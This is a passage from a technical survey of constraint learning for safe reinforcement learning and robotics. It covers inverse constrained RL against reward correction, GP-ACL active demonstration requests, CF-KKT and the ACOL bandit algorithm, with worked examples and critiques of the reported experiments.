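The method also inherits the assumption that the expert is optimal. If a driver misses a legal shortcut out of habit, the shortcut looks forbidden to the agent. Better exploration only makes the agent more confident in this mistake, because it measures more precisely how much time the driver could have saved. A smaller problem is that the constant $\sigma$ depends on the smallest true advantage, which the agent cannot know before it has finished learning, so someone has to guess that value to run the stopping rule as written.

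### Whether a separate constraint is needed at all

Most of $\sigma$ comes from comparing rewards in order to decide which actions to penalise. A simpler approach would be to learn the penalty directly. Constrained reinforcement learning usually replaces the constraint with a penalty anyway, by maximising

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

and raising the multiplier $\lambda$ for as long as the policy exceeds its budget. ICRL therefore nests three searches, one for the policy, one for $\lambda$ and one for $c$. Only the product $\lambda c$ affects what the agent does, so a learner can search for a single correction $\Delta r = -\lambda c$ that makes the expert's policy optimal for the reward $r + \Delta r$. This is *inverse reward correction* (IRC). Experiments published in 2024 had found that the simplification improved performance, which raised the question of why anyone should learn constraints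 separately.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares IRC and ICRL for a learner that samples a simulator evenly. The sample bound grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for IRC and $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for ICRL, a hundredfold difference at a discount of 0.9. Unlike the IRC bound, the ICRL bound also increases as the smallest reward advantage shrinks. IRC only has to find some reward under which the expert's choices are best, whereas ICRL has to establish which untaken actions would have earned more under the original reward, so that it can put a cost on only those actions. Because both results are upper bounds, they suggest that IRC needs less data but don't prove it for any particular problem, although the earlier experiments also suggest it.

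The saving reduces safety when conditions change. A correction is a finite penalty, and a large enough reward can outweigh it, as in the earlier example where a less rewarding detour sent the agent back onto the barred path. A change in the environment's dynamics can also make the penalty too small. If roadworks double the length of the detour, a penalty that was just large enough to keep the agent off the shortcut is no longer enough. Yue and colleagues prove that differences in reward or transitions between the old and new environments can cancel a correction. A learned cost function with a hard limit avoids this problem because no amount of reward makes a forbidden action acceptable. Yue and colleagues also derive a condition on how similar the two environments must be for the transferred cost function to give a nearly optimal policy, and their experiments support both sides of the trade-off.

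IRC is therefore probably the better choice for an agent that will work only where it was trained. An agent that has to cope with new rewards or new dynamics has reason to do the extra work of learning a separate constraint, but the proof of safety covers only the places where the constraint mattered in both environments. In the two gridworlds with incomplete constraints, the agent never had reason to mark some of the forbidden cells. If someone moved the target so that the fastest route crossed one of those cells, even a perfectly transferred cost function would let the agent go through it.

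## Requesting informative demonstrations: Gaussian process active constraint learning

BEAR and PCSE missed some forbidden cells because those cells never blocked a faster route. A learner that can choose where the expert starts and finishes can pick points between which such a cell does block a faster route. Qiu and colleagues applied this idea to robots that move through continuous space in an algorithm called GP-ACL (Gaussian process active constraint learning). GP-ACL picks two points, asks the expert to travel between them, and uses the resulting path to decide what to request next. It appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026.

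### What a bend in the path reveals

The expert in GP-ACL wants a short, smooth path and minimises the sum of squared steps,

$$c = \sum_t \|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2 .$$

When nothing is in the way, the best path is a straight line of evenly spaced points. It shows that those points are permitted, but not where the permitted region ends. If the path bends, a constraint must have kept the expert from cutting the corner there. A demonstration therefore locates the boundary only where the path touches it.

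The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions make this exact. They are equations that a locally optimal solution to a constrained problem satisfies, under mild technical conditions. With $x$ permitted where $g(x) \le 0$, as before, each point on the path satisfies

$$\nabla_{x_t} c + \lambda_t \nabla g(x_t) + (\text{terms for known constraints}) = 0, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, g(x_t) = 0 .$$

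The multiplier $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the unknown constraint affects the path. By the last equation, it can be nonzero only on the boundary, where $g = 0$.

On a path through $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ with both ends fixed, the gradient of the cost at the middle point is $2(2x_t - x_{t-1} - x_{t+1}) = (0,4)$. It would be zero if the expert had been free to move that point, so the constraint term must cancel it, which gives $\lambda\nabla g = (0,-4)$. The middle point must therefore lie on the boundary, and the forbidden region is below it because $g$ increases downwards. The equation gives only the product $\lambda\nabla g$, so it determines the direction of the boundary but not how steeply $g$ rises beyond it.

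A real robot's path may also bend because the robot cannot turn on the spot. GP-ACL therefore checks whether the known constraints, including the robot's dynamics, could explain the path at that point with $\lambda_t = 0$. If they can't, the point is *tight*, meaning it touches the unknown boundary. The check is a linear program, and a second linear program estimates the gradient. Both come from the 2021 Gaussian process method for planning under unknown constraints. The check can miss a point where the path only grazes the boundary, but it never marks a point as tight when it isn't, as long as the demonstration is exactly locally optimal.

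Local optimality means that no small change would improve the path. An expert who walks left around a building when the right side is shorter still satisfies this condition, and the KKT conditions locate the wall correctly. The inference from lower-cost trajectories in the four-corridor example would wrongly imply here that something forbids the shorter route.

### Choosing the start and the goal

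GP-ACL fits a Gaussian process to the tight points, giving each one the value zero and its estimated gradient. The gradients are essential because every measured value is zero, so a fit to the values alone would have a mean of zero everywhere.

Ideally, the learner would choose the start and goal whose path has the largest total variance at its tight points. It can't compute this, because the expert's path depends on the constraint it is trying to learn. GP-ACL instead draws several plausible constraint functions from the Gaussian process and plans a request as if each were true. Suppose one of these samples is $\hat g(x,y) = 1 - x^2 - y^2$, which forbids a disc of radius 1. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

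1. Find the point on the sampled boundary where the Gaussian process has the largest variance. Say this is the top of the disc, $(0,1)$.
2. Step slightly into the forbidden region by following the gradient, which is $(0,-2)$ here. A step size of 0.1 leads to $(0, 0.8)$.
3. Draw a line through that point at right angles to the gradient. The disc covers this line from $x=-0.6$ to $x=0.6$. In three or more dimensions there are many such lines, and the algorithm takes the one on which the forbidden stretch extends furthest.
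4. Put the start and the goal at the nearest permitted points on either side, just beyond $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$.
5. Request the demonstration. The disc blocks the straight line, so the shortest path goes over the top and follows the boundary through about 74 degrees.
6. Add the new tight points and refit the Gaussian process.

Placing the endpoints close to the disc makes the demonstration more informative. With endpoints three units to either side on the same line, the path would follow the boundary for only about 8 degrees.

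A requested demonstration can also fail to improve the Gaussian process. If the true disc has a radius of 0.7, the straight line is clear and the expert walks along it. That path rules out the sampled disc, but the training data contain only tight points and this path has none, so the Gaussian process does not change. The next round draws new random samples from the same distribution and may repeat the mistake. The method does not use the simplest evidence in any demonstration, that every point the expert visited is permitted.

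### Bulges and dents

The search above works where the forbidden region bulges outward, because a shortest path touches the boundary there, like a taut string. Where the boundary dents inward, the path runs straight across the dent and doesn't touch the bottom.

For dents, GP-ACL searches along the gradient instead of at right angles to it. One endpoint lies inside the dent and the other on the far side of the obstacle, so the expert has to leave the dent and go around the obstacle. Because the shape is unknown, GP-ACL runs both searches for every sampled constraint, so ten samples would produce twenty requests per round.

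Even the second search is limited on a flat map, where a pure shortest path can't press against the floor of a dent. The permitted space there is locally convex, so cutting straight across would always shorten the path. The demonstration presses against the rim instead, and the Gaussian process has to infer the floor from nearby contacts. A robot with momentum can avoid this limit if it runs wide on a bend and pushes against the outer wall.

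### Results against random requests

Qiu and colleagues compare GP-ACL with a baseline that picks starts and goals at random. They sample points across the space and report the fraction that each learned constraint classifies correctly as permitted or forbidden. The unicycle is a simple model of a wheeled robot that drives and steers, and the double integrator is a point whose acceleration the controller sets.

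| System | Forbidden region | GP-ACL | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Rounded diamond | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
| Unicycle | Two ellipses | 1.0 | 0.9912 |
| Unicycle | Hourglass | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
| Quadcopter | Hourglass in 3D | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |
| Double integrator | Rounded diamond | 0.9952 | 0.9900 |
| Double integrator | Two ellipses | 0.9960 | 0.9868 |
| Double integrator | Hourglass | 0.9956 | 0.9652 |
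| Double integrator | Rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 |
| Double integrator | Three ellipsoids in 3D | 0.9914 | 0.9724 |

The unicycle figures come from 2,500 sampled points. GP-ACL misclassified 1, 0 and 11 of them on the three shapes, compared with 53, 22 and 127 when demonstrations were requested at random. For the quadcopter, with 27,000 points, errors fell from about 1,558 with random requests to 219 with GP-ACL. Both methods classified most of each obstacle's interior correctly, but GP-ACL made fewer errors near the boundaries. Even a few errors there matter, because an efficient planner will send the robot right along the boundary.

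Choosing which demonstrations to request helped most with the hourglass. Its flat version has a deep dent on each side, narrowing from about 7.4 units at its widest to 2.6 at the waist. GP-ACL was least accurate on the rectangle, probably because a Gaussian process favours smooth functions and fits sharp corners badly.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a robot arm with seven joints, both in simulation and on hardware. In the slices they show, the learned region has fewer errors than the baseline's. They give no accuracy figure because, they say, a seven-dimensional space is difficult to sample. That reason is weak for the simulated arm, where the forbidden region is an ellipsoid with a known formula. The ellipsoid fills 3.7% of the smallest box around it, so about 370 of 10,000 random points in that box would fall inside it, enough for a useful estimate. Measuring accuracy would be harder for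 the physical obstacle, because someone would have to work out which combinations of joint angles hit it.

Random requests are also a weak baseline. Many random pairs of points can be joined by a straight line that avoids the obstacle, and a demonstration between them adds nothing to the training data. A better baseline would place the endpoints on opposite sides of the estimated obstacle, without using the variance. Beating it would show that targeting uncertainty helps, whereas the present results could come largely from demonstrations touching the obstacle more often. Qiu and colleagues also report a single accuracy for each case, with no spread over repeated runs, although both methods involve chance.

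Research on reward learning gives another reason to compare several selection rules. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests whole trajectories, on the grounds that driving in a simulator is more natural for a person than labelling unrelated snapshots. It reports that an earlier heuristic for choosing such trajectories can prevent learning completely. It also proves a guarantee for one of its own two methods, whereas GP-ACL has no comparable guarantee.

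### When the requested start is forbidden

GP-ACL applies two safety conditions to each start and goal. The point must be permitted under the sampled constraint by a margin $\delta$, and it must be permitted under the whole Gaussian process with probability at least $\beta$. The preprint prints the second condition as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v(x)}}\right) \ge \beta ,$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sign is wrong. Permitted points have $g \le 0$, so the probability that $x$ is permitted is $\Phi(-m/\sqrt v)$, and the printed condition demands a high probability that the point is forbidden. A point with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 0.5, which is very likely permitted, fails the printed test. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text describes the correct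 condition.

The condition is weak even with the sign corrected. The experiments use $\beta = 0.55$ for most endpoints, which allows up to a 45% chance that a point is forbidden, and $\beta = 0.3$ for the start point in the search for dents, which allows up to a 70% chance. Qiu and colleagues also often replace both conditions with large penalties in the optimisation, so a chosen point may fail them.

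The margin $\delta$ adds little because it is only 0.001 in most experiments. In the disc example, it moves the endpoints outward by less than a thousandth of a unit. If the true radius were 1.01 instead of 1, both endpoints would be inside the obstacle unless the probability condition had pushed them further out.

A stricter $\beta$ would conflict with the purpose of the request. At $\beta = 0.95$, the mean at an endpoint must be at least 1.64 standard deviations below zero. The standard deviation is large where the learner needs demonstrations, so the endpoints would have to move away from those regions, and the path would then touch less of the boundary.

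A human expert could refuse to start from a forbidden point. The refusal would be equivalent to a "no" label on that point, but GP-ACL has no step that uses it. For a physical robot, someone who knows the constraint should check the endpoints before the robot moves to them.

### The expert GP-ACL needs

In the experiments, a numerical solver that knows the true constraint generates the demonstrations by minimising the squared-step cost. People are less exact than the solver. Suppose a person walking from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ across open ground passes through $(0, 0.01)$. The gradient of the cost there is $(0, 0.04)$, so an exact test would report an obstacle. Any version for human experts therefore needs a tolerance, but a larger tolerance also makes the test miss gentle contact with real obstacles.

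In *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025) extend the KKT approach to robots with noisy motion and incomplete measurements. The expert follows one feedback policy, planned to stay safe under the worst possible noise, and the learner sees several runs with different noise. They prove that the method recovers the expert's policy accurately and estimates conservatively which policies are safe. Handling this noise is a different problem from learning from an expert who makes careless mistakes.

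The learner also has to know what cost the expert is minimising. If someone bends their path to avoid the draught from a window, GP-ACL will infer an obstacle beside the window. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) relaxes this assumption by recovering the cost function together with the constraint. When the cost is uncertain, a bend that would be informative under a known cost may be explained by either the cost or a constraint, so GP-ACL would need to account for both when choosing a request.

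### Bayesian queries before GP-ACL

Active queries about constraints began in discrete problems. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual single best guess with a probability distribution over constraints. For a possible constraint $C$ and demonstrations $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(C \mid D) \propto P(D \mid C)\,P(C) .$$

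Papadimitriou and colleagues' algorithm, BICRL, accepts suboptimal demonstrations, partial trajectories and unconnected state-action pairs, so a request could be as small as one action in one state. They present active learning as one of the main uses of the distribution it infers.

The corridors show how a distribution can guide a query. If the agent knows their lengths and considers the two surviving hypotheses equally likely, the 8-step corridor has a 0.5 probability of being forbidden. A yes-or-no belief with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The variance is zero for the other three corridors, so the agent should ask about the 8-step one.

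This approach takes much more computation as the space grows. A 7 by 7 grid has $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion, possible sets of forbidden cells, and testing how well each one explains the demonstrations requires finding good behaviour under it. A continuous space has no finite list of sets. GP-ACL avoids the enumeration by extracting boundary points directly from each path. Qiu and colleagues point out that, unlike the earlier active methods, it also doesn't need examples of violations.

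Variance doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be, so GP-ACL would treat an uncertain boundary around a flower bed like an equally uncertain one around a cliff. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, present a successor to BICRL that learns from people's preferences between groups of demonstrations, including how strongly they prefer one group to another (the margin). They suggest using these margins to choose queries, so that the severity of a violation counts, but leave this to future work.

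It also has no rule for when to stop. Its default of three iterations gives two rounds of requests, however much uncertainty remains. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this part of the problem. The user sets a desired confidence in the constraint, and the algorithm helps determine whether the existing demonstrations are enough to reach it.

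### Getting more from existing demonstrations

Sometimes no expert is available for new requests. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper shares two authors with GP-ACL, combine the KKT conditions with the simulated higher-reward runs described earlier. Their method, counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), trains a neural network to represent the constraint. One part of the training objective penalises constraints under which the expert's behaviour would violate the KKT conditions or the constraint itself. The other part, called counterfactual regularization, raises the constraint's value along simulated runs that earn more reward than the expert.

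An earlier method in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) also sampled lower-cost trajectories as examples of unsafe behaviour, but it relied on known dynamics and a known form of constraint. CF-KKT requires neither, and by default it simulates 24 steps at a time because some violations take time to develop. In a task where a simulated cheetah must not run too far backwards, none of the selected runs violated the constraint at the first step, but 83% did at the last. Across five robot tasks, at least 92% of the selected runs contained a real violation.

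Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with each source of evidence alone. In a task where a four-legged robot must keep below a speed limit, the true constraint permits 77% of the transitions in a mixed dataset. The learned constraint permitted none of them with simulated runs alone, 99% with the KKT conditions alone, and 68% with both. The simulated runs help the network rank dangerous states above safe ones, while the expert's data show roughly where the boundary between them lies.

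The combined constraint led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier method ICSDICE on all five tasks. On the speed-limit task, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per thousand steps, while the average reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. CF-KKT learned these constraints from safe expert data alone, but the experiments used additional, possibly unsafe data to train the final policies for all the methods.

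CF-KKT still needs many demonstrations. Each maze came with about 30,000 expert transitions, as many as in a thousand 30-step GP-ACL demonstrations. The method also needs a known, differentiable reward, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated runs depend on how accurate the learned dynamics are away from the expert's path. If the expert never went near an obstacle, short simulated runs around the demonstrations won't reach it. The network also outputs one constraint without a measure of uncertainty, so a learner that could ask for another demonstration would need something like GP-ACL's Gaussian process to decide where that demonstration should start.

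## Testing only the options that could change the decision: the ACOL algorithm

GP-ACL requests demonstrations wherever its Gaussian process is most uncertain, even if no good route would pass there. An agent making a single choice can save effort by ignoring uncertainty that doesn't affect that choice. In the corridor example, asking about the 8-step corridor was useless while the 6-step one was open.

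Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL) turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* for problems where the agent knows the reward of every option but needs costly, noisy trials to find out which options are permitted. In one of their examples, a manufacturer wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can work out the calories from the recipe but has to run taste tests to find out whether enough customers like a cookie.

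### The problem

There is a finite list $\mathcal{X}$ of options, and a vector $x$ of $d$ features describes each one. An option has reward $\theta^T x$, where the agent knows $\theta$, and constraint value $\phi^T x$, where it does not know $\phi$. The option is permitted if its constraint value is zero or less. Each trial of $x$ returns $\phi^T x$ plus random noise, and the agent tries to find

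$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X},\ \phi^T x \le 0} \theta^T x$$

in as few trials as possible. Lindner and colleagues call this constrained linear best-arm identification ("arm" is the usual word for an option in such problems, after the levers of slot machines). Since all options share the same $\phi$, a trial of one cookie also provides information about recipes with similar ingredients.

The agent may try forbidden options during testing, as long as its final recommendation is permitted. This is reasonable for a carmaker that tests driving controllers in a simulator, the application Lindner and colleagues had in mind.

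### How many trials any method needs

Suppose the agent divides its trials among the options in proportions $\lambda(x)$, and let $A_\lambda = \sum_x \lambda(x)\, x x^T$. After $n$ trials with noise of variance 1, the estimate of an option's constraint value has variance $\|x\|^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}}/n$, where $\|x\|^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}} = x^T A_\lambda^{-1} x$. To tell which side of the boundary the option is on, the agent needs a standard error smaller than the distance $|\phi^T x|$, so it needs more than $\|x\|^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}}/(\phi^T x)^2$ trials.

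Lindner and colleagues turn this reasoning into a lower bound. If a method may be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, its expected number of trials is at least

$$2\log\!\left(\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\right)\ \max_{x:\ \theta^T x \ge \theta^T x^*} \frac{\|x\|^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}}}{(\phi^T x)^2}.$$

The maximum covers only the options that earn at least as much as the best permitted one. To prove this, Lindner and colleagues look for the smallest change in $\phi$ that would alter the correct answer. Such a change must either forbid $x^*$ or permit a higher-earning option. A reliable method needs enough data to distinguish the true $\phi$ from this nearest alternative. Whether a lower-earning option is permitted doesn't affect the answer, so the bound requires no trials to settle it.

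Under the bound, options near the boundary also need the most trials. For an option that shares no features with the others, an error probability of 5% requires at least 106 trials if its constraint value is 0.2 from the boundary, and at least 424 if it is 0.1 away.

### Which options are still worth testing

From the trials so far, least-squares regression gives an estimate $\hat\phi$ and an interval for each option's constraint value,

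$$[\,l(x),\,u(x)\,] = \hat\phi^T x \pm \sqrt{2\log(|\mathcal{X}|/\delta)}\ \|x\|_{A^{-1}},$$

where $A$ now adds up $xx^T$ over the actual trials. With high probability, all the intervals contain the true values. An option with $l(x) > 0$ is then forbidden, and one with $u(x) \le 0$ is permitted. If $\bar r$ is the highest reward among the options already known to be permitted, the options still worth testing are

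$$\mathcal{U} = \{x : l(x) \le 0 < u(x)\ \text{ and }\ \theta^T x > \bar r\}.$$

Here is an example with five options:

| Option | Reward | Interval for the constraint value | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | [0.2, 0.6] | Forbidden |
| B | 4 | [−0.3, 0.4] | Uncertain, and would be the best if permitted |
| C | 3 | [−0.6, −0.1] | Permitted, so $\bar r = 3$ |
| D | 2 | [−0.2, 0.3] | Uncertain, but earns less than C |
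| E | 1 | [−0.9, −0.5] | Permitted, but earns less than C |

Only B still needs testing, because the agent will choose B if it is permitted and C if it isn't. Whether D is permitted is also uncertain, but the agent would not choose D either way.

*Pure uncertainty sampling* ignores rewards and always reduces the largest uncertainty. Suppose that the five options share no features, that all trials are equally noisy, and that B's true constraint value is −0.1. The agent has to narrow B's interval from a width of 0.7 to about 0.2. ACOL uses all its remaining trials on B. Uncertainty sampling also starts with B, which has the widest interval, but soon moves on to C and D and then to A and E. By the time B's interval is narrow enough, uncertainty sampling has narrowed all five intervals to about 0.2, using about 4.5 times as many additional trials as ACOL.

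With shared features, the two approaches choose the proportions

$$\lambda^{\text{uncertainty}} = \arg\min_\lambda \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \|x\|_{A_\lambda^{-1}}, \qquad \lambda^{\text{ACOL}} = \arg\min_\lambda \max_{x\in\mathcal{U}} \|x\|_{A_\lambda^{-1}},$$

which differ only in the set of options whose uncertainty counts. PCSE's restriction to plausibly optimal policies applies the same principle to exploration.

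### Rounds and the stopping rule

The intervals above are valid only if the agent fixes its sequence of trials before seeing any of the results. ACOL therefore works in rounds:

1. Compute the proportions $\lambda^{\text{ACOL}}$ for the current set $\mathcal{U}$.
2. Convert them into a list of trials long enough to make every interval in $\mathcal{U}$ at most $2^{-t}$ wide after round $t$.
3. Run the whole list and estimate $\phi$ from this round's data alone.
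4. Recompute the intervals and remove from $\mathcal{U}$ every option that is now known to be permitted, forbidden or too low in reward.
5. Stop if $\mathcal{U}$ is empty, and recommend the highest-earning option known to be permitted. Otherwise start the next round.

Lindner and colleagues prove that ACOL returns the best permitted option with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their upper bound on the number of trials contains the same ratio as the lower bound, but takes its maximum over $\mathcal{U}$, because the options that earn at least as much as $x^*$ aren't known in advance. In the worst case, both bounds grow as $d/C^2$, where $C$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest option.

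Because of its constants, ACOL can still use many more trials than the lower bound. Suppose B is the only uncertain option from the start and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. ACOL's first three rounds then take 244, 1,151 and 5,017 trials. It most likely stops after the third, for a total of 6,412 trials, about 15 times the lower bound of 424.

An option exactly on the boundary would never leave $\mathcal{U}$ unless a better one turned out to be permitted, so ACOL might run forever. ACOL also doesn't account for how much a test could gain. If B earned 3.01 instead of 4, ACOL would use just as many trials for a possible improvement of 0.01. Lindner and colleagues suggest a version that stops when its budget runs out and recommends the best option known to be permitted, which would limit both problems.

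A greedy variant, G-ACOL, tests one option at a time. It picks the member of $\mathcal{U}$ with the largest $\|x\|_{A^{-1}}$, keeps all its data and can stop after any trial. Because each choice depends on earlier results, its intervals must be about $\sqrt d$ times wider to remain valid.

### Synthetic experiments

The first synthetic problem has many irrelevant features. Only two of its $d+1$ options compete for the best reward, one at a distance $\varepsilon$ inside the boundary and one at the same distance outside. The others are permitted but earn nothing. By the formulas above, an ideal learner needs trials in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, whereas uncertainty sampling needs $d/\varepsilon^2$, or 40 times as many with 40 features. In the experiments, uncertainty sampling and testing all options equally often needed more trials as irrelevant features were added, but ACOL did not.

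In the second problem, Lindner and colleagues drew up to 100 options at random from a sphere in up to 100 dimensions. Every method found the right answer on both problems. ACOL needed the fewest trials of any practical method with a guarantee, and came close to an "oracle" that used the true $\phi$ to plan its trials.

G-ACOL did worse than ACOL when it used its theoretical intervals. Narrower intervals, set by hand, reduced the number of trials by orders of magnitude and still always led to the right answer. They were still wide, extending $0.5\,\|x\|_{A^{-1}}$ either side of the estimate, which is ten standard errors because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05. The theoretical formulas, as printed, allow for noise twenty times larger, which may explain much of the reduction in trials.

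It is less clear that the choice of option within $\mathcal{U}$ matters much. On the sphere problem, with hand-set intervals, testing the highest-reward option in $\mathcal{U}$ beat G-ACOL, and picking from $\mathcal{U}$ at random did well in some cases. G-ACOL did at least as well as these simpler rules on the other problems. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from leaving out options that can't affect the decision.

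Another experiment measured how many extra trials a learner needs if it avoids violations. Ten options were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with reward and constraint value both equal to position, and those up to 0.25 were permitted. A learner that tested only options already known to be permitted needed far more trials than G-ACOL. The best permitted option is at 2/9, where the unknown slope $\phi$ has only 2/9 of the effect it has at 1, so learning the slope equally well takes about 20 times as many trials there as at 1. On the other synthetic problems this cautious learner got stuck, because testing the options known to be permitted gave too little information about the rest.

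### The driving experiment

In the driving experiment, the agent chooses among precomputed controllers for a car on a simulated three-lane highway with one other car. It is rewarded for keeping to a target speed. The unknown constraint is a weighted sum of six features. The largest weights are on getting too close to the other car (0.8) and driving backwards (0.5), with smaller ones on leaving the road and speeding (0.3 each).

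The agent gets only yes-or-no feedback on each controller. The simulation generates each answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the true constraint value. A controller with a value of 0.1 is judged forbidden 55% of the time, and one on the boundary half the time. ACOL needed about 100,000 answers, and some of the other methods needed millions. With hand-set intervals, which remove the guarantee, the number fell to about 1,000. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need 278 hours to give 100,000 answers but less than three to give 1,000, so only the version without a guarantee is practical with human feedback.

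Demonstrations could reduce the number further. In *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lindner (2023) proposes learning an initial constraint from demonstrations with another algorithm, CoCoRL, and then refining it with ACOL.

### Constraints and penalties when the task changes

Lindner and colleagues also used the driving simulator to compare two ways of representing the same preferences. One car maximised reward subject to the constraint. The other maximised $\theta^T x - \lambda\,\phi^T x$, with the preferences as a penalty of strength $\lambda$. They then changed the task in two ways:

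- The car had to pull over to the right instead of keeping its speed. The old penalty was now too strong, so the penalised car did not pull over. The constrained car completed the task safely.
- Three vehicles blocked the road. The penalised car tried to drive between them to keep its speed, whereas the constrained car stopped.

The penalty needed a different $\lambda$ in each scenario to work. Even with the smallest $\lambda$ that made it obey the constraint, the penalized car earned less reward than the constrained car, including in the original scenario.

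A small example shows why tuning $\lambda$ may not be enough. Suppose three policies earn rewards of 10, 4 and 0 and have costs of 2, 0.9 and 0, with a cost limit of 1. The best permitted policy earns 4. If $\lambda$ is below 5, the penalised agent picks the policy that earns 10 and breaks the limit. If $\lambda$ is above 5, it picks the one that earns nothing. No $\lambda$ leads it to the policy that earns 4. Yue and colleagues rely on a theorem that the right multiplier recovers the best constrained reward under mild conditions, but the theorem applies when policies can randomise, and the driving policies were fixed sequences of 20 actions.

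Both cars used the true weights $\phi$, so this experiment compares the representations but doesn't test how well either can be learned. Lindner also reports results with learned preferences at a simulated road intersection, where the algorithms saw safe demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. Policies based on learned penalties broke the constraints substantially more often on the new task, probably because the penalties were no longer the right size. CoCoRL's policies remained safe.

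However, some of CoCoRL's safety in that comparison comes from its conservative choice of policies, not just from using a constraint. It accepts only policies whose average features are a mixture of those in the safe demonstrations, and when it can't find one, it uses a controller that stands still. Learned constraints can also fail to transfer, as in the earlier example of a car with different brakes.

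### Beyond a linear constraint and a finite list

ACOL assumes that the constraint is linear in hand-chosen features. If passengers accept high speed and a small gap to the car ahead separately, but object to the two together, no linear constraint on speed and gap can express this. Giving each option its own feature makes any constraint linear, but then a trial of one option gives no information about the others.

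*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) drops the linearity assumption, allows several constraints, and treats the reward as unknown. In its main example, a chemist looks for the most potent drug that is soluble and not too toxic, with a separate experiment for each property. The chemist can rule out a drug by showing either that it fails a safety test or that it is less potent than a safe alternative. The number of experiments needed grows as one over the square of the gap between the drug and the safety limit, or between its potency and that of the alternative. If a drug's potency is 0.02 below the best and its toxicity is 0.3 above the limit, ruling it out takes about 2,500 units of testing by potency but only about 11 by toxicity.

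The chemist doesn't know these gaps in advance. Checking safety first wastes tests on weak drugs close to the safety limit, and checking potency first wastes them on strong drugs that are obviously toxic. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm therefore tests both properties of the most promising drugs side by side. The number of tests it needs matches their lower bound as the permitted error probability approaches zero. It also outperformed other methods on real drug-discovery data.

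Other recent work changes the goal. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) keeps the linear model but treats the reward as unknown and fixes the number of trials in advance. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, consider several objectives and look for every permitted option that no other permitted option beats on all of them.

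In *Bayesian Optimisation*, Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025) assume neither a linear constraint nor a finite list of options. They model the objective and each constraint with a Gaussian process over a continuous range of designs, such as the shapes of an aircraft wing, where a single simulation can take hours. For each possible measurement, their algorithm estimates how much the result would improve the recommended design on average, and divides this by the measurement's cost. The recommended design is the one with the highest product of estimated objective and probability of being permitted.

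This accounts for the size of the gain, which ACOL ignores. If B in the five-option example has even odds of being permitted, a conclusive test raises the expected reward from 3 to 3.5. If B's reward were only 3.01, the gain would be 0.005. Testing D gains nothing. But scoring each measurement separately can leave new regions unexplored, because finding out whether a distant design is permitted and measuring its performance each seem useless without the other. The algorithm therefore also considers measuring everything at one point together. Wang Lin and colleagues report that it beat existing methods on standard test problems. Lindner and colleagues kept to linear constraints so that they could prove how many trials ACOL needs, whereas extensions of Bayesian optimisation to unknown constraints have mostly been heuristic.

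The drug and wing methods still test forbidden options, which is harmless in a simulation or a test tube but not on a public road. According to Lindner and colleagues, an earlier method for finding the best option without violating constraints had to assume that the agent can vary one feature at a time. *Safety by Design* (2026) addresses continuous actions in changing circumstances, with constraints on the cost actually incurred.

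## Asking which side effects are permitted

ACOL avoids trying options that cannot affect its choice. A robot carrying out a long task should be similarly selective when it asks which side effects are permitted, because almost any route to the goal changes something along the way. The robot might dirty a carpet, move a box or leave a door open. The user minds only some of these side effects and rarely has the patience to list them all in advance.

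Zhang, Durfee and Singh have written two papers on how a robot should choose which side effects to ask about. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), the robot already has a safe way to do the task and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the robot starts without a safe way to do the task and asks one question at a time until it finds one or can prove that none exists. In both papers, the robot knows exactly how its environment works and is uncertain only about what the user permits.

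### Free, locked and unknown features

Both papers describe a state by its *features*, such as the robot's position, whether a carpet is clean and whether a door is open. The robot may change the *free* features, such as its own position, and must never change the *locked* ones, such as the state of a priceless vase. The rest are *unknown* to the robot, but the user knows whether each one is free or locked. The robot can ask about an unknown feature, and the user's answer reclassifies it as free or locked.

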